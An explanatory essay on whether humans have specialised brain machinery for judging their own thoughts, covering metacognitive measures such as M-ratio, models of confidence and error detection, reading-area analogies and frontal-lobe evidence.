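# Do humans have specialised brain architecture for evaluating their own thoughts?

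## What is self-evaluation, and what would count as specialised architecture for it?

Self-evaluation is judging one's own thoughts, answers and actions, rather than things in the world. For example, someone adding 47 and 38 might forget to carry the one, write 75 instead of 85, and feel that the total is wrong before checking it or being told. Psychologists treat self-evaluation as one side of metacognition, the larger ability to monitor and control one's own mental processes. Feeling that the total is wrong is part of monitoring, and adding the numbers again is part of control.

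People can evaluate their own thoughts some of the time, with mixed success. How the brain does this is an open question. Humans might have machinery specialised for evaluating thoughts, as the ear has machinery specialised for turning vibration into nerve signals. Or the general-purpose tissue that adds, remembers and plans might learn, through practice and correction, to judge how well it does those things. The brain could also combine the two in various ways. Proust's (2025) encyclopedia article *Metacognition* discusses a closely related dispute under the heading "The architecture controversy".

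Self-evaluation matters in everyday life because people act on it. *Metacognition and Confidence*, a review by Fleming (2024), gives the example of a student who stops studying too early because they wrongly feel they know the material. The origin of the ability also matters to people who build AI systems. If brains develop it through ordinary learning, machines might develop it through ordinary training, but it could be harder to copy if natural selection had to shape it over a long period.

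### Two levels of thinking

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divided a thinking system into an object-level, which carries out tasks such as recalling a word or adding a column of numbers, and a meta-level, which holds a running model of that work. Monitoring is the upward flow of information about the state of the work, which updates the model. Control is the downward flow of information by which the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops the work. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

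The meta-level has a model of the object-level, but not the other way round. Nelson and Narens did not count two heads of department who tell each other about their departments as a meta-level and an object-level, because neither is above the other. They also pointed out that issuing commands (control) does not by itself provide information about how the work is going, so they made monitoring a logically separate component.

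Nelson and Narens's main illustration is a student preparing for an exam. The student sets a target for how well to know each item, studies the item, and judges whether the target has been met. If it hasn't, the student keeps studying, perhaps with a different strategy, and otherwise moves on to the next item. This process works only as well as the student's judgement, which can be poor. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens described, learners were told to study each item until they were sure of getting it completely right on a later test, but they recalled 49% of the items.

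Early results suggested that people judge their own learning more accurately after a brief delay than straight after studying. This is probably partly because people who quiz themselves immediately can retrieve the item from short-term memory, where it will not be next week. On this evidence, monitoring resembles an inference from whatever clues are available, some of them misleading. Nelson and Narens therefore treated introspection as a specialist in optics treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions deserve study along with its valid output.

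Nelson and Narens defined the two levels by the direction in which information flows between them. This definition does not require the levels to occupy different brain tissue, and one network could in principle fill both roles at different moments. A single box in the diagram may also represent more than one process. Nelson and Narens distinguished three predictions that learners make: how hard an item will be to learn, how well they will later recall an item they can recall now, and whether they know an item they cannot bring to mind. The three correlated only weakly, and Nelson and Narens inferred that the structure behind them probably has several dimensions.

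### Four acts that share a name

At least four different activities go under the name of self-evaluation, and findings about one may not carry over to the rest.

Most laboratory evidence concerns confidence, a person's estimate of how likely their own answer or action is to be correct. In a typical experiment, a person sees a faint striped pattern, says whether it tilts left or right, and then rates how sure they are. Researchers call the judgement about the pattern first-order because it is about the world, and the confidence rating second-order because it is about the first judgement.

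Detecting an error usually feels different from rating one's confidence. A typist who hits the wrong key knows it at once, without being asked. Researchers have often classed this ability as cognitive control, the set of functions that keep behaviour on task, but Fleming counts it as metacognition. Part of the case for relating it to confidence is that researchers study the two by making people fail in different ways. *Metacognition* (Fleming, Dolan and Frith, 2012), summarising work by Yeung and Summerfield, explains that confidence researchers usually degrade the quality of the evidence, for instance by making a pattern fainter, while error researchers restrict its quantity by hurrying people. A single account of how evidence builds up over time could cover both.

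A person can also wonder whether they locked the front door or only imagined doing so. Psychologists call the ability to tell real events from imagined ones reality monitoring. The 2023 meta-analysis *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* sets out the leading account, in which people infer a memory's source from clues because the memory has no label that gives it. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort of constructing them. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) describe the risk of mistaking simulation for reality as a drawback of being able to imagine at all.

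Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, studied people who sometimes mistook an imagined signal for a perceived one during a detection task. Their confidence ratings did not reveal the error. Reality monitoring and confidence may be separate mechanisms, or a single mechanism may serve both and be misled by a vivid signal. Either way, a study of confidence cannot replace a study of reality monitoring.

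Self-evaluation can also mean checking an argument. Someone reads that all roses are flowers and that some flowers fade quickly, and has to decide whether it follows that some roses fade quickly. It does not, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Fleming counts judgements about one's own solution to a logic puzzle as metacognition, and reports that the accuracy of such reflective judgements is more closely related to metacognitive sensitivity on other tasks than to IQ. This is some reason to think that the same ability is involved in both. But a person can check an argument by working through it again from the start, which is first-order reasoning done twice. Whether checking an argument involves anything more is much less clear than it is for a quick feeling of doubt.

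A related ambiguity affects all four. Fleming and colleagues distinguish second-order behaviour, which is a decision about another decision, from second-order representation, which is an internal state that represents that other decision. A person may say "unsure" because the pattern looked faint. That rating is second-order behaviour, but the person made it by attending to the pattern, without examining their own thinking.

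### Sensitivity, bias and M-ratio

Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 two-choice questions and get 75 right. After each answer, they say "sure" or "unsure". Anna says "sure" after 60 of her 75 right answers and 5 of her 25 wrong ones. Ben says "sure" after 45 of his 75 right answers and 15 of his 25 wrong ones.

Ben says "sure" 60% of the time whether he is right or wrong, so his answers are right 75% of the time whichever word he uses. Anna says "sure" 80% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong. Her answers are therefore right 92% of the time when she says "sure" (60 out of 65) and 43% of the time when she says "unsure" (15 out of 35). The two answer equally well and say "sure" about equally often (65 times for Anna, 60 for Ben), but only Anna can tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

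Psychologists call what Anna has and Ben lacks metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is the general tendency to report high or low confidence, whatever the accuracy. A person who said "sure" 100 times out of 100 would have a large bias and no sensitivity. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes the opposite extreme, a person so shy or humble that they rate every answer low, which hides whatever insight they have. Everyday talk of overconfidence blurs the distinction, as does a questionnaire that asks people once to rate their memory from one to ten. The distinction is basic to the question of brain architecture because an injury that made patients more boastful would change their bias but might not affect their ability to recognise a mistake.

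Sensitivity also rises and falls with performance on the task. Someone who is purely guessing gets half of a set of two-choice questions right by luck, and has no way to tell the lucky answers from the wrong ones. On an easy test, the same person will seem far better at judging their own answers. Comparing a patient with a healthy volunteer, or memory with vision, therefore requires correcting for how well each task was performed.

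The usual correction starts from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence. It assumes that each left-tilted pattern produces an internal signal that varies from one occasion to the next in a bell curve, and that right-tilted patterns produce a second bell curve overlapping the first. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and expresses how well the person can do the task. It comes from the formula

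d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of left-tilted patterns that the person calls "left", F is the share of right-tilted patterns that the person wrongly calls "left", and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A person who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of pattern has H = 0.75 and F = 0.25. The z values are 0.674 and −0.674, so d′ is 1.35.

For a given d′, the theory also determines how well confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones if the person rated confidence ideally on the evidence behind each answer. Meta-d′ is the d′ that such an ideal rater would need to produce the confidence ratings the person actually gave. It is in the same units as d′, which allowed Fleming and Lau to propose the ratio meta-d′/d′, called the M-ratio.

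A third person, Carla, also has 75 right and a d′ of 1.35. She says "sure" after 60 of her right answers and 16 of her wrong ones. An ideal rater would produce that pattern with a d′ of only about 0.95, so Carla's M-ratio is 0.95 divided by 1.35, or about 0.70. On Fleming and Lau's reading, about 30% of the evidence available for her decisions was lost by the time she rated her confidence. Ben's M-ratio is zero. Anna's is about 2, which is above the theory's maximum for someone whose confidence rests only on the evidence behind the answer. She would need something extra, such as a second look after answering, as the person with the wrong sum may well have had.

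M-ratio is widely used, but *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found that most such measures give unstable scores when the same people return for another session.

### Three things "specialised" could mean

A claim that humans have specialised architecture for self-evaluation could be any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that thoughts are evaluated by a separable mechanism, one that can fail or improve while the thinking itself stays the same. We would see this pattern if a head injury made Anna judge her answers the way Ben does, but she still got 75 right. Fleming's review lists roughly similar results from people and monkeys after the front of the frontal lobes was damaged or briefly disrupted. The reasoning comes from the psychologist Saul Sternberg. His paper *Separate modifiability, mental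 modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* proposed dividing a complex mental process into parts by finding one factor that changes part A but not part B, and another that changes B but not A.

That standard is hard to meet in full here because sensitivity depends on how well the thinking goes, so it is difficult to change the thinking without also changing its evaluation. This dependence is a large part of why researchers use M-ratio. Henson (2011) also cautions, in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, that data two modules would produce do not necessarily prove there are two, because some of the same patterns are compatible with one. Fleming and colleagues concluded from the brain-damage cases only that judging a decision requires at least some degree of separate representation.

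Dedicated tissue is a stronger claim than a separable mechanism. It means a brain region or circuit used mainly for self-evaluation. A region that was active whenever people rated their confidence, but just as active when they planned a route or held a phone number in mind, would be useful for self-evaluation without being dedicated to it. To show that a region is dedicated, researchers therefore have to compare self-evaluation with other demanding tasks. Dedicated tissue more or less implies a separable mechanism, but the reverse does not hold, because a patch of general-purpose cortex might produce an answer and a moment later run a distinct process that assesses it.

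The claim of an inherited design is that natural selection shaped some brain machinery to evaluate a person's own thoughts, and that this role does not have to be learned. The role itself must be inherited, as blinking at an approaching object presumably is. It is not enough for the tissue to be inherited, because genes help to build every part of the brain and all learning depends on inherited tissue. The design need not have its own brain region. Selection could have favoured a way of computing certainty that occurs throughout the cortex, wherever a decision forms.

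One much-discussed proposal, that people judge their own thoughts by turning mindreading on themselves, fits none of the three neatly. Mindreading is the ability to work out what other people think, want or know. As Proust recounts, the psychologists John Flavell and Henry Wellman held in the 1970s that metacognition is by nature a form of social cognition, and some philosophers and psychologists still defend the mindreading view. Others reply that animals and infants that cannot yet reason about minds rely on feelings of certainty and doubt instead. If the mindreading view is right, natural selection may well have shaped the brain machinery for self-evaluation, but for understanding other people, and the tissue would be dedicated to thinking about minds in general.

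### What reading shows about dedicated tissue

A brain region can be specialised for a task without having evolved for it, though people often assume that one implies the other. Reading is the standard example, and it also helps illustrate what the basic methods of brain research can establish.

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of nerve activity. It can show where activity rises during a task, but not whether the task depends on that activity. Lesion studies examine people with brain damage and can show which abilities fail when particular tissue is lost, although natural damage is seldom confined to one area. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt a patch of cortex in healthy volunteers. It can test whether that patch contributes to an ability, at least for areas near the surface of the brain.

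In people who can read, a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, responds more strongly to written words than to other things they see. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area. Damage there can selectively impair reading. In *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, Fernandes and Kolinsky (2015) cite a patient described by the neurologist Déjerine in 1892, who lost the ability to read after a lesion in this part of the brain but could still write.

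Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025), in *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, produced much the same condition for a few seconds at a time. Their patient was a 38-year-old woman who had electrodes in her brain as part of her treatment for epilepsy. When the researchers passed a weak current through one site in the region, she could no longer read words at a glance and had to spell them out slowly, letter by letter. She could still name pictures, write to dictation and read three-digit numbers aloud. The current also abolished the electrical response to words that they had recorded at that site. This is only one patient, but a selective response and a selective failure at the same site are together about the strongest evidence one can get for dedicated tissue.

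But the brain's reading area cannot have evolved for reading, because writing is about 5,000 years old and mass literacy only a few centuries old, as Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) point out in *The reading brain*. For *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, starting before the first year of school. As the children learned which letters make which sounds, spots that responded specifically to written words emerged at the usual location. The same spots had previously responded weakly to pictures of tools, and they kept that response while gaining a stronger one to words.

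Ghuman and colleagues argue that the area ends up in nearly the same place in everyone because that site already has suitable wiring. It receives detailed input from the centre of gaze and connects to circuits for naming objects and for matching lip movements to speech sounds. On this view, people inherit a suitable site, which takes on its specialised function through practice. This general idea is called neuronal recycling, and the 2024 study *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes it as the dominant explanation of how cortex comes to specialise in cultural inventions.

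Evidence from twins supports the same conclusion. In *Investigating Unique Environmental Contributions to the Neural Representation of Written Words*, Park, Park and Polk (2012) scanned 16 pairs of identical twins. Within a pair, responses in the reading area were less alike for words and pronounceable non-words than for consonant strings and invented letters. Identical twins who grow up together share their genes and their home, so the extra difference for words presumably reflects each twin's own experience, provided that measurement error was about equal across the conditions. By contrast, *Genetic influence is linked to cortical morphology in category-selective areas* (2020), a study of 424 twins, found that maps of the areas that respond to faces, bodies and places were more similar in identical than in fraternal pairs, as expected if genes influence them.

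As with reading, a brain region could become dedicated to self-evaluation through learning. Even if damage to some frontal region reliably and severely reduced people's M-ratio and affected nothing else, the region could have acquired that role during childhood, as people spent years being told to check their work and learning from their mistakes. Dedicated tissue is therefore not enough to show inherited design, but the design could still be inherited. Writing is too recent for a reading area to have evolved for it, whereas self-evaluation may be very old. Ghuman and colleagues also report a continuing debate over whether the reading area represents words as such or does a more general job that reading relies on heavily.

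### What each claim predicts

The three claims predict different evidence. In several cases a claim makes no prediction, so a striking result may settle less than it seems to.

| Evidence | Separable mechanism | Dedicated tissue | Inherited design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain damage | Some damage lowers M-ratio and leaves accuracy alone | Damage at a consistent site does this and spares other demanding abilities | No clear prediction, since learned skills can also fail selectively |
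| Imaging | Some activity follows confidence or error when accuracy and difficulty are equal | One site responds far more to self-evaluation than to other hard tasks | The response appears early, before much practice |
| Twins | No prediction | No prediction | If people differ for genetic reasons, identical twins have more similar M-ratios than fraternal twins |
| Infants | No prediction | No prediction, since tissue can specialise later | Signs of self-evaluation appear before speech and teaching |
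| Other animals | No prediction | No prediction | Related species show the ability without lessons in it |

The criterion in the imaging row is hard to meet because people tend to be unsure on the difficult trials. Park and colleagues note that attention, difficulty and time spent on a task all affect the size of the fMRI response, so a region that responds more when people are unsure may be reflecting these factors rather than self-evaluation.

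Twin studies are also limited evidence about inherited design, because they explain only why people differ from one another. A design that everyone inherited in the same form would produce no such differences, so weak genetic influence on M-ratio would not refute an inherited design. Strong genetic influence would not prove one either, because genes can affect how quickly a person learns a skill.

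Infants offer a more direct test. Proust cites experiments that found signs of confidence-based decisions and error monitoring at 12 and 18 months, and others in which 20-month-olds turned to a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was. Toddlers do not talk about their mental states until their third year, so these children cannot have got the ability from discussing their own thoughts. They could still have learned it through trial and error, though. The same problem arises with animals. Proust lists monkeys, dolphins, rodents and corvids among the species that appear to monitor their own perception or memory, but laboratory animals usually receive long training with rewards. A monkey that declines difficult trials after thousands of rounds of practice is weaker evidence for an inherited design than one that does so the first time it meets a new kind of test.

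## Does judging a decision require a second mechanism?

The simplest account of confidence has no separate evaluator. Answers that rest on strong evidence are right more often than answers that rest on weak evidence, so a person could base their confidence directly on the strength of the evidence that produced the answer. Psychologists call this a first-order model of confidence. If it were correct and complete, people would have no separable mechanism for judging simple decisions, because anything that impaired their ability to judge a decision would also impair their ability to make it.

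### One sample of evidence

Suppose a person watches a cloud of dots that drifts right (+1) on half of the trials and left (−1) on the other half. The brain registers the motion as a single number, x, drawn from a bell curve centred on the true direction with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The person answers "right" when x is above zero and "left" when it is below.

At any value of x, the curve for rightward motion is exp(2x) times as high as the curve for leftward motion, and this ratio gives the odds that the dots moved right. The chance that the answer is correct is therefore

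P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|))

where |x| is the distance of x from zero. An x of 0.5 gives 73%, and an x of 2 gives 98%. Over many trials the person answers correctly 84% of the time and tends to be surer of the right answers than of the wrong ones, without ever examining their own thinking.

The formula never gives less than 50%. If x had favoured left, the person would have answered "left", so the evidence always supports the answer at least weakly. A system like this can be unsure, but unlike people, such as the typist in the previous section, it can never conclude that it has just made a mistake.

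Other results look like error detection but don't require it. As a task gets easier, people often become more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones, as if they had partly noticed their errors. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, showed by simulation that a first-order model produces the same pattern. If the curves are centred on +0.5 and −0.5, the samples that cause wrong answers lie an average of 0.64 past zero. With the curves centred on +2 and −2, wrong answers are rare and that average drops to 0.37. Errors on easier trials therefore come from weaker evidence, which is why confidence in them is lower.

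Fleming also separates certainty about the world from confidence in one's own decision. In the first-order model the two are equal. But they differ when someone is 98% certain that the dots moved right and realises that they have pressed "left". Their confidence in that answer should be 2%, and to work this out they need to know what they did as well as what they saw.

### Choice and confidence in the same neurons

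Recordings from monkeys gave the first-order account some early support. Kiani and Shadlen (2009) trained monkeys to report the direction of ambiguous moving dots by looking at one of two targets, and rewarded correct choices. On some trials the monkeys could instead look at a third target, a "sure bet" that always gave a smaller reward. The researchers recorded from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex towards the back of the brain.

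The review *Metacognition in human decision-making* explains that while the monkey watches the dots, the neurons that represent the target it will choose normally fire faster and faster, and those that represent the other target become relatively quiet. The build-up is stronger when the motion is clearer. Another review, *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders*, reports that the firing was at an intermediate level when the monkeys took the sure bet. The same neurons therefore carried information about which target the monkey would choose and whether it was sure enough to choose one.

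Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded from many neurons in the same area at once. Just before a monkey reported its choice, some of these neurons carried information about whether the choice was correct. Zylberberg and Shadlen showed that this information would be enough to produce the patterns of confidence that humans show.

This is good evidence that the brain doesn't need a separate store of evidence for confidence. It is weaker evidence that the brain needs no further mechanism, because some other circuit may have to convert the intermediate firing into a decision to take the sure bet. A single area may also hold more than one representation of a decision. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to signal first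 that they had made up their minds and only later what they had decided. They concluded that the parietal cortex represented the decision in distinct but coordinated ways.

### More evidence after the answer

A first-order system can discover its mistakes if it keeps receiving evidence. Suppose x is 0.5 and the person answers "right". A moment later, the brain finishes processing the motion and gets a second sample of −1.5. The two samples add to −1, which favours left. The chance that "right" was correct is now 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 12%, and the person should conclude that they probably made a mistake.

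The second sample of evidence is the same kind as the first, and the brain can weigh it in the same way. The brain only needs to add a record of the answer, so that the person can compare it with what they now believe. Keeping that record is a very small second mechanism, if it counts as one.

Pleskac and Busemeyer (2010) developed the idea into a model called two-stage dynamic signal detection. A person answers when the accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. Evidence then continues to accumulate for a while, and confidence depends on the final total. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the motion pushes the total towards the correct answer by 0.5 per second on average. One second after a right answer, the total averages 1.5 in favour of that answer. One second after a wrong answer, it averages 0.5 in favour of that answer, and after three seconds it averages 0.5 against it.

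In this model, people detect errors when later evidence contradicts their answer, so they should detect more errors if they have longer to think and more unprocessed evidence to draw on. Fleming and Daw doubt that this is enough to explain how people notice some errors almost as they make them. They think such fast detection suggests that evidence against the answer was building up in parallel before the person responded.

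### Judging oneself as one would judge someone else

Fleming and Daw proposed a more general, second-order model, which starts from the problem of judging another person. Suppose Dana watches the dots and gives an answer, and Eli watches the same dots and has to say how likely Dana is to be right. Eli cannot see Dana's evidence, so he has to rely on his own sample, Dana's answer and some idea of how reliable each of them is. Fleming and Daw argued that people judging their own answers may be in much the same position as Eli, because the information that guides their confidence is not identical to the information that guided their choice.

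Suppose both samples have a spread of 1 and their errors are unrelated. Dana answers "right", and Eli's sample is −1.5, which favours left by 20 to 1. But Dana is right 84% of the time, so her answer favours right by about 5 to 1. Combining these, Eli should give Dana a 21% chance of being correct. This is higher than the 12% in the earlier example because Eli doesn't know that Dana's evidence was weak, so he has to assume her average reliability. If Eli's sample were zero, he would have learned nothing from the dots, but he should still be 84% confident in her answer.

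The result also depends on how closely the two samples are related. If they always agree, the second-order model becomes the first-order one, and errors can't be detected. Eli judges best when his evidence is precise and he doesn't share Dana's mistakes. This is how the model explains M-ratios above 1, like Anna's in the previous section. When the evidence behind confidence is noisier, the model produces M-ratios below 1, like Carla's.

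Fleming and Daw left open where a person's second sample comes from. It might come from a separate pathway, from the same neurons a little later, or from a noisy copy of the original evidence. The second-order model therefore proposes a second calculation but not necessarily separate brain tissue. Fleming and Daw also showed that the two simpler models are special cases of it. One of these, post-decision accumulation, holds only if the brain keeps all the evidence it had when it made the choice. If some of that evidence fades, the person's answer becomes a useful clue to what it was.

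This leads to the odd prediction that making a choice should help people to judge it. Fleming and Daw discuss an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which participants saw a word and had to decide whether it was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Those who rated their confidence after deciding had higher metacognitive sensitivity than those who rated it after seeing the word but before deciding. They were also less confident overall, as the model predicts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

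*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which people judged their decisions more accurately when information about their own response was available. Confidence fell in only one of them. But Matthews and colleagues (2025) found that the order of decisions and confidence ratings has little effect on metacognition. Actions probably inform confidence in some tasks, but the effect is too inconsistent to show that people normally judge themselves as Eli judges Dana.

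### Which models fit best

*How Do Humans Give Confidence?* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2023) compared 14 models on three large datasets in which people made simple visual judgements and rated their confidence. It scored each model by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises each adjustable parameter. The table shows how many points worse each model scored than the best one, summed across participants.

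| Task | Participants and trials each | Best model | Runner-up | Two-stage accumulation | Second-order model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a grid has more Xs or Os | 59; 3,500 | Unsteady boundaries | Noisy estimate of reliability, 125 behind | 374 behind | 219 behind |
| Which way a pattern tilts, at three levels of difficulty | 20; 2,800 | Unsteady boundaries | Two correlated samples, 74 behind | Over 225 behind | Over 225 behind |
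| Which way dots move, at eight levels of difficulty | 45; 1,600 | Evidence for the chosen answer only | Evidence plus visibility, 268 behind | Over 1,063 behind | Over 1,063 behind |

The model that did best in the first two comparisons slightly changes the first-order account. A person divides the range of evidence into levels of confidence, for example by saying "sure" whenever |x| is above 1.5. In this model, the boundaries between levels vary from trial to trial without changing the answer itself, and the boundaries for high confidence vary the most.

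In the third experiment, confidence rose as the motion became clearer even when people answered wrongly, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. Shekhar and Rahnev suggest that people could see how scrambled the dots were and used this to judge how hard the trial was. The best-performing model in this experiment bases confidence only on the evidence for the chosen answer. It had been among the worst in the first two experiments, and its lead over the runner-up in the third was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 30 points behind to 803 ahead.

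Shekhar and Rahnev then combined unsteady boundaries with a direct effect of visibility (how easy the trial appears). The combined model beat the previous winner by 215 points in the third experiment. In the second, it trailed the winner by 68 points, a difference too small to be reliable. They could not test it in the first experiment, which had only one level of difficulty.

None of the three models with separate signals for choice and confidence did consistently well, and Shekhar and Rahnev took this as a reason to doubt that people use separate signals. One of the three came second in the tilt experiment. But when Shekhar and Rahnev generated artificial data from that model, their method usually failed to identify it as the source, so its ranking is weak evidence.

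The winning model has one stream of evidence, but its noise affects only confidence, so the step that turns evidence into a rating can get worse while the answers stay as good as before. By the definition used here, that step is a separable mechanism, though a minimal one, because only a set of unsteady boundaries is separate. When Shekhar and Rahnev tested participants individually, adding these boundaries significantly improved on the plain first-order model for only 67 of the 124 (54%).

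However, these experiments were a poor test of error detection. In the second and third, people gave their answer and their confidence with the same click, so they had no time to gather more evidence or to take their own answer into account. The confidence scale in the second experiment ran from 50% to 100%, so people could not report that they had probably made a mistake. Shekhar and Rahnev also left out response times, which the two-stage model was partly designed to explain. They acknowledge that processing after the decision is likely to matter when people have to answer quickly. The comparison strongly supports the view that a single stream of evidence is enough for unhurried confidence ratings, but we can learn little from it about how a typist notices a slip.

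### When confidence and accuracy come apart

Confidence and accuracy usually rise and fall together, as one might expect if the same evidence produces both the answer and the confidence. But Rahnev, in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026), counts well over 50 studies from the previous 15 years in which one condition produced higher confidence than another but equal or lower accuracy.

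Perhaps the first example came from Tulving (1981), who showed people a series of pictures and later asked them which picture in a pair they had studied. The wrong picture closely resembled either the right one or a different picture from the series that was not on display. People were more accurate but less confident when the two pictures in the pair were alike.

A single mechanism can produce this kind of reversal. In the example with the dots, the curves were centred on +1 and −1 with a spread of 1. If the person says "sure" whenever |x| is above 1.5, they will be right 84% of the time and sure 31% of the time. If another condition moves the centres to +2 and −2 and widens the spread to 2.5, the person will be right less often, 79% of the time. But large values of |x| will be more common, so if they keep the same boundary they will be sure 66% of the time. The reversal happens because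 the person has not adjusted the boundary for the noisier evidence.

Rahnev calls this variance neglect and considers it the most promising explanation for most known cases. It fits a finding that magnetic pulses to the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident, presumably because the pulses added noise to what they saw. People do adjust their boundaries somewhat when the noise changes, but the explanation requires only that they adjust too little.

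A rival explanation is the positive evidence rule, which performed best in Shekhar and Rahnev's third comparison. Under this rule, people choose by comparing the evidence for both options, but base their confidence only on the evidence for the option they chose. This would explain why people are more confident when researchers strengthen the evidence for both options equally. For instance, when people judge which of two overlaid striped patterns has the higher contrast, they are more confident if both patterns are vivid, even if they are no more accurate.

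Rahnev tested the positive evidence rule with a simulation in which a person judges which of two circles contains more dots. On easy trials, with 100 dots against 80, the simulated person is right 83% of the time. On hard trials, with 100 against 99, they are right 52% of the time. If confidence depended only on the larger count, they would be highly confident on 27% of the easy trials and 43% of the hard ones. Real people are more confident on the easy trials. A rule based on the difference between the two counts reproduces this pattern, with high confidence on 64% of the easy trials and 48% of the hard ones.

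Confidence does sometimes depend on information that plays no part in the choice. People who were falsely told they were worse than others at a task later became less confident in it, but no less accurate. Confidence also carries over from one trial to the next, even when the trials involve different tasks, and the physical effort of responding can affect it too. In these cases, the brain must have some step at which such information can influence the confidence rating without influencing the answer.

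That is still modest evidence for a separable mechanism. Most of these studies compare average confidence between conditions, so they measure something closer to bias than to sensitivity. Cases where sensitivity changes but accuracy doesn't are stronger evidence, and they come mainly from studies of frontal lobe damage and disruption.

### A network that learned to judge itself

In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ordinary neural network would develop human-like confidence. Their network turned an image into an internal code and passed it to two output layers. One layer identified what was in the image. The other estimated the chance that this answer was correct, and the researchers trained it with a target of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. They trained some networks on handwritten digits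 and others on photographs of objects, and varied the contrast and noise of the images.

The networks developed the same biases as people, although nobody had trained them to. Their confidence rose when Webb and colleagues raised the contrast and the noise together so that accuracy stayed the same, and also when they overlaid two digits and strengthened both. A version that learned from rewards instead of labelled answers had the same bias. It judged the orientation of patterns and, much like Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys, could decline a trial for a small guaranteed reward. It declined less often when the signal and the noise were both high.

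The networks also reproduced a stranger result from Maniscalco and colleagues. When one of two patterns has a fixed contrast and the other gets stronger, people become better at telling them apart but worse at judging whether they were right when they choose the fixed one. That is, d′ rises while meta-d′ falls. A plain first-order model cannot produce this pattern because it always keeps the two equal.

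To find out why, Webb and colleagues used a second kind of network to reduce each training image to a point on a plane. Each class of image formed a stretched-out cloud of points, about 2.4 times as long as it was wide, and the clouds for two classes pointed about 51 degrees apart. The bell curves in the standard models have neither feature. With clouds of this shape, subtracting the evidence against an answer from the evidence for it no longer gives the best estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. An ideal observer, which makes the best possible estimate, had the same biases as the networks and people.

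Much of this came from the variety of contrasts in the training images. When all the images had the same contrast, the angle between the clouds shrank to about 11 degrees. Changing the training images also changed the networks' biases in predictable ways. On this account, the apparent flaw in human confidence is a sensible response to the world in which people learned to see.

Other explanations differ in the details, but they don't require a separate system that examines the decision either. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, showed that an ideal reasoner also gives extra weight to evidence for the chosen answer if it considers many more alternatives than the experimenter has in mind. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports similar biases in other image-recognition networks,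 which Rahnev attributes to variance neglect.

Webb and colleagues concluded that their network used the same internal variable for its decisions and its confidence. However, the network was not a pure first-order system, because it had a second output, which the researchers built in and trained using feedback about which answers were right. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can teach a system to judge its answers if it has an output for the judgement and feedback to learn from, but not that a system would begin to judge itself without them.

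People would also have to learn from limited experience. Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender (2024), in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, point out that nobody could learn the chance of being right separately for every combination of evidence and response time. They propose that people instead learn a simple approximation with two settings, one for how reliable they think their evidence is and one for their general level of confidence. The model fitted people's choices, response times and confidence ratings together.

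Webb and colleagues' network also reproduced some features of blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex can guess correctly about things they report not seeing. Their guesses are far better than chance, but they have little idea which ones are right. The network did this while using a common variable to make decisions and evaluate them, so a striking loss of self-evaluation after brain damage need not mean that the damage destroyed a separate evaluator.

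## Is any region of the human brain dedicated to self-evaluation?

Two parts of the frontal lobes are the main candidates. The anterior prefrontal cortex lies just behind the forehead and includes the frontal pole. The anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface, where the two hemispheres face each other, and is active when people make errors or face conflicting options. If either region were dedicated to self-evaluation, altering it should affect how well people judge their own answers and little else. Only studies of brain damage and brain stimulation can test this directly.

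### Brain structure

People differ in how well they judge their own answers. In *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure*, Fleming, Weil and colleagues (2010) looked for matching differences in the brain. Thirty-two healthy volunteers saw two brief displays, one of which contained a striped patch with higher contrast than the others. They said which display contained that patch and rated their confidence from one to six. The researchers adjusted the contrast for each person so that everybody was right about 71% of the time.

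Their measure of metacognitive sensitivity was equivalent to the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Anna, from the earlier example, would score 0.8, and Ben would score 0.5. The volunteers' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.75, although their accuracy ranged only from 70% to 74%. Scores from the two halves of each person's trials correlated at 0.69, so the differences between people were fairly stable. This is modest evidence for a separable mechanism, because self-evaluation varied while accuracy hardly did. But the unsteady boundaries in Shekhar and Rahnev's model could also explain this variation, if some people's boundaries vary more than others'.

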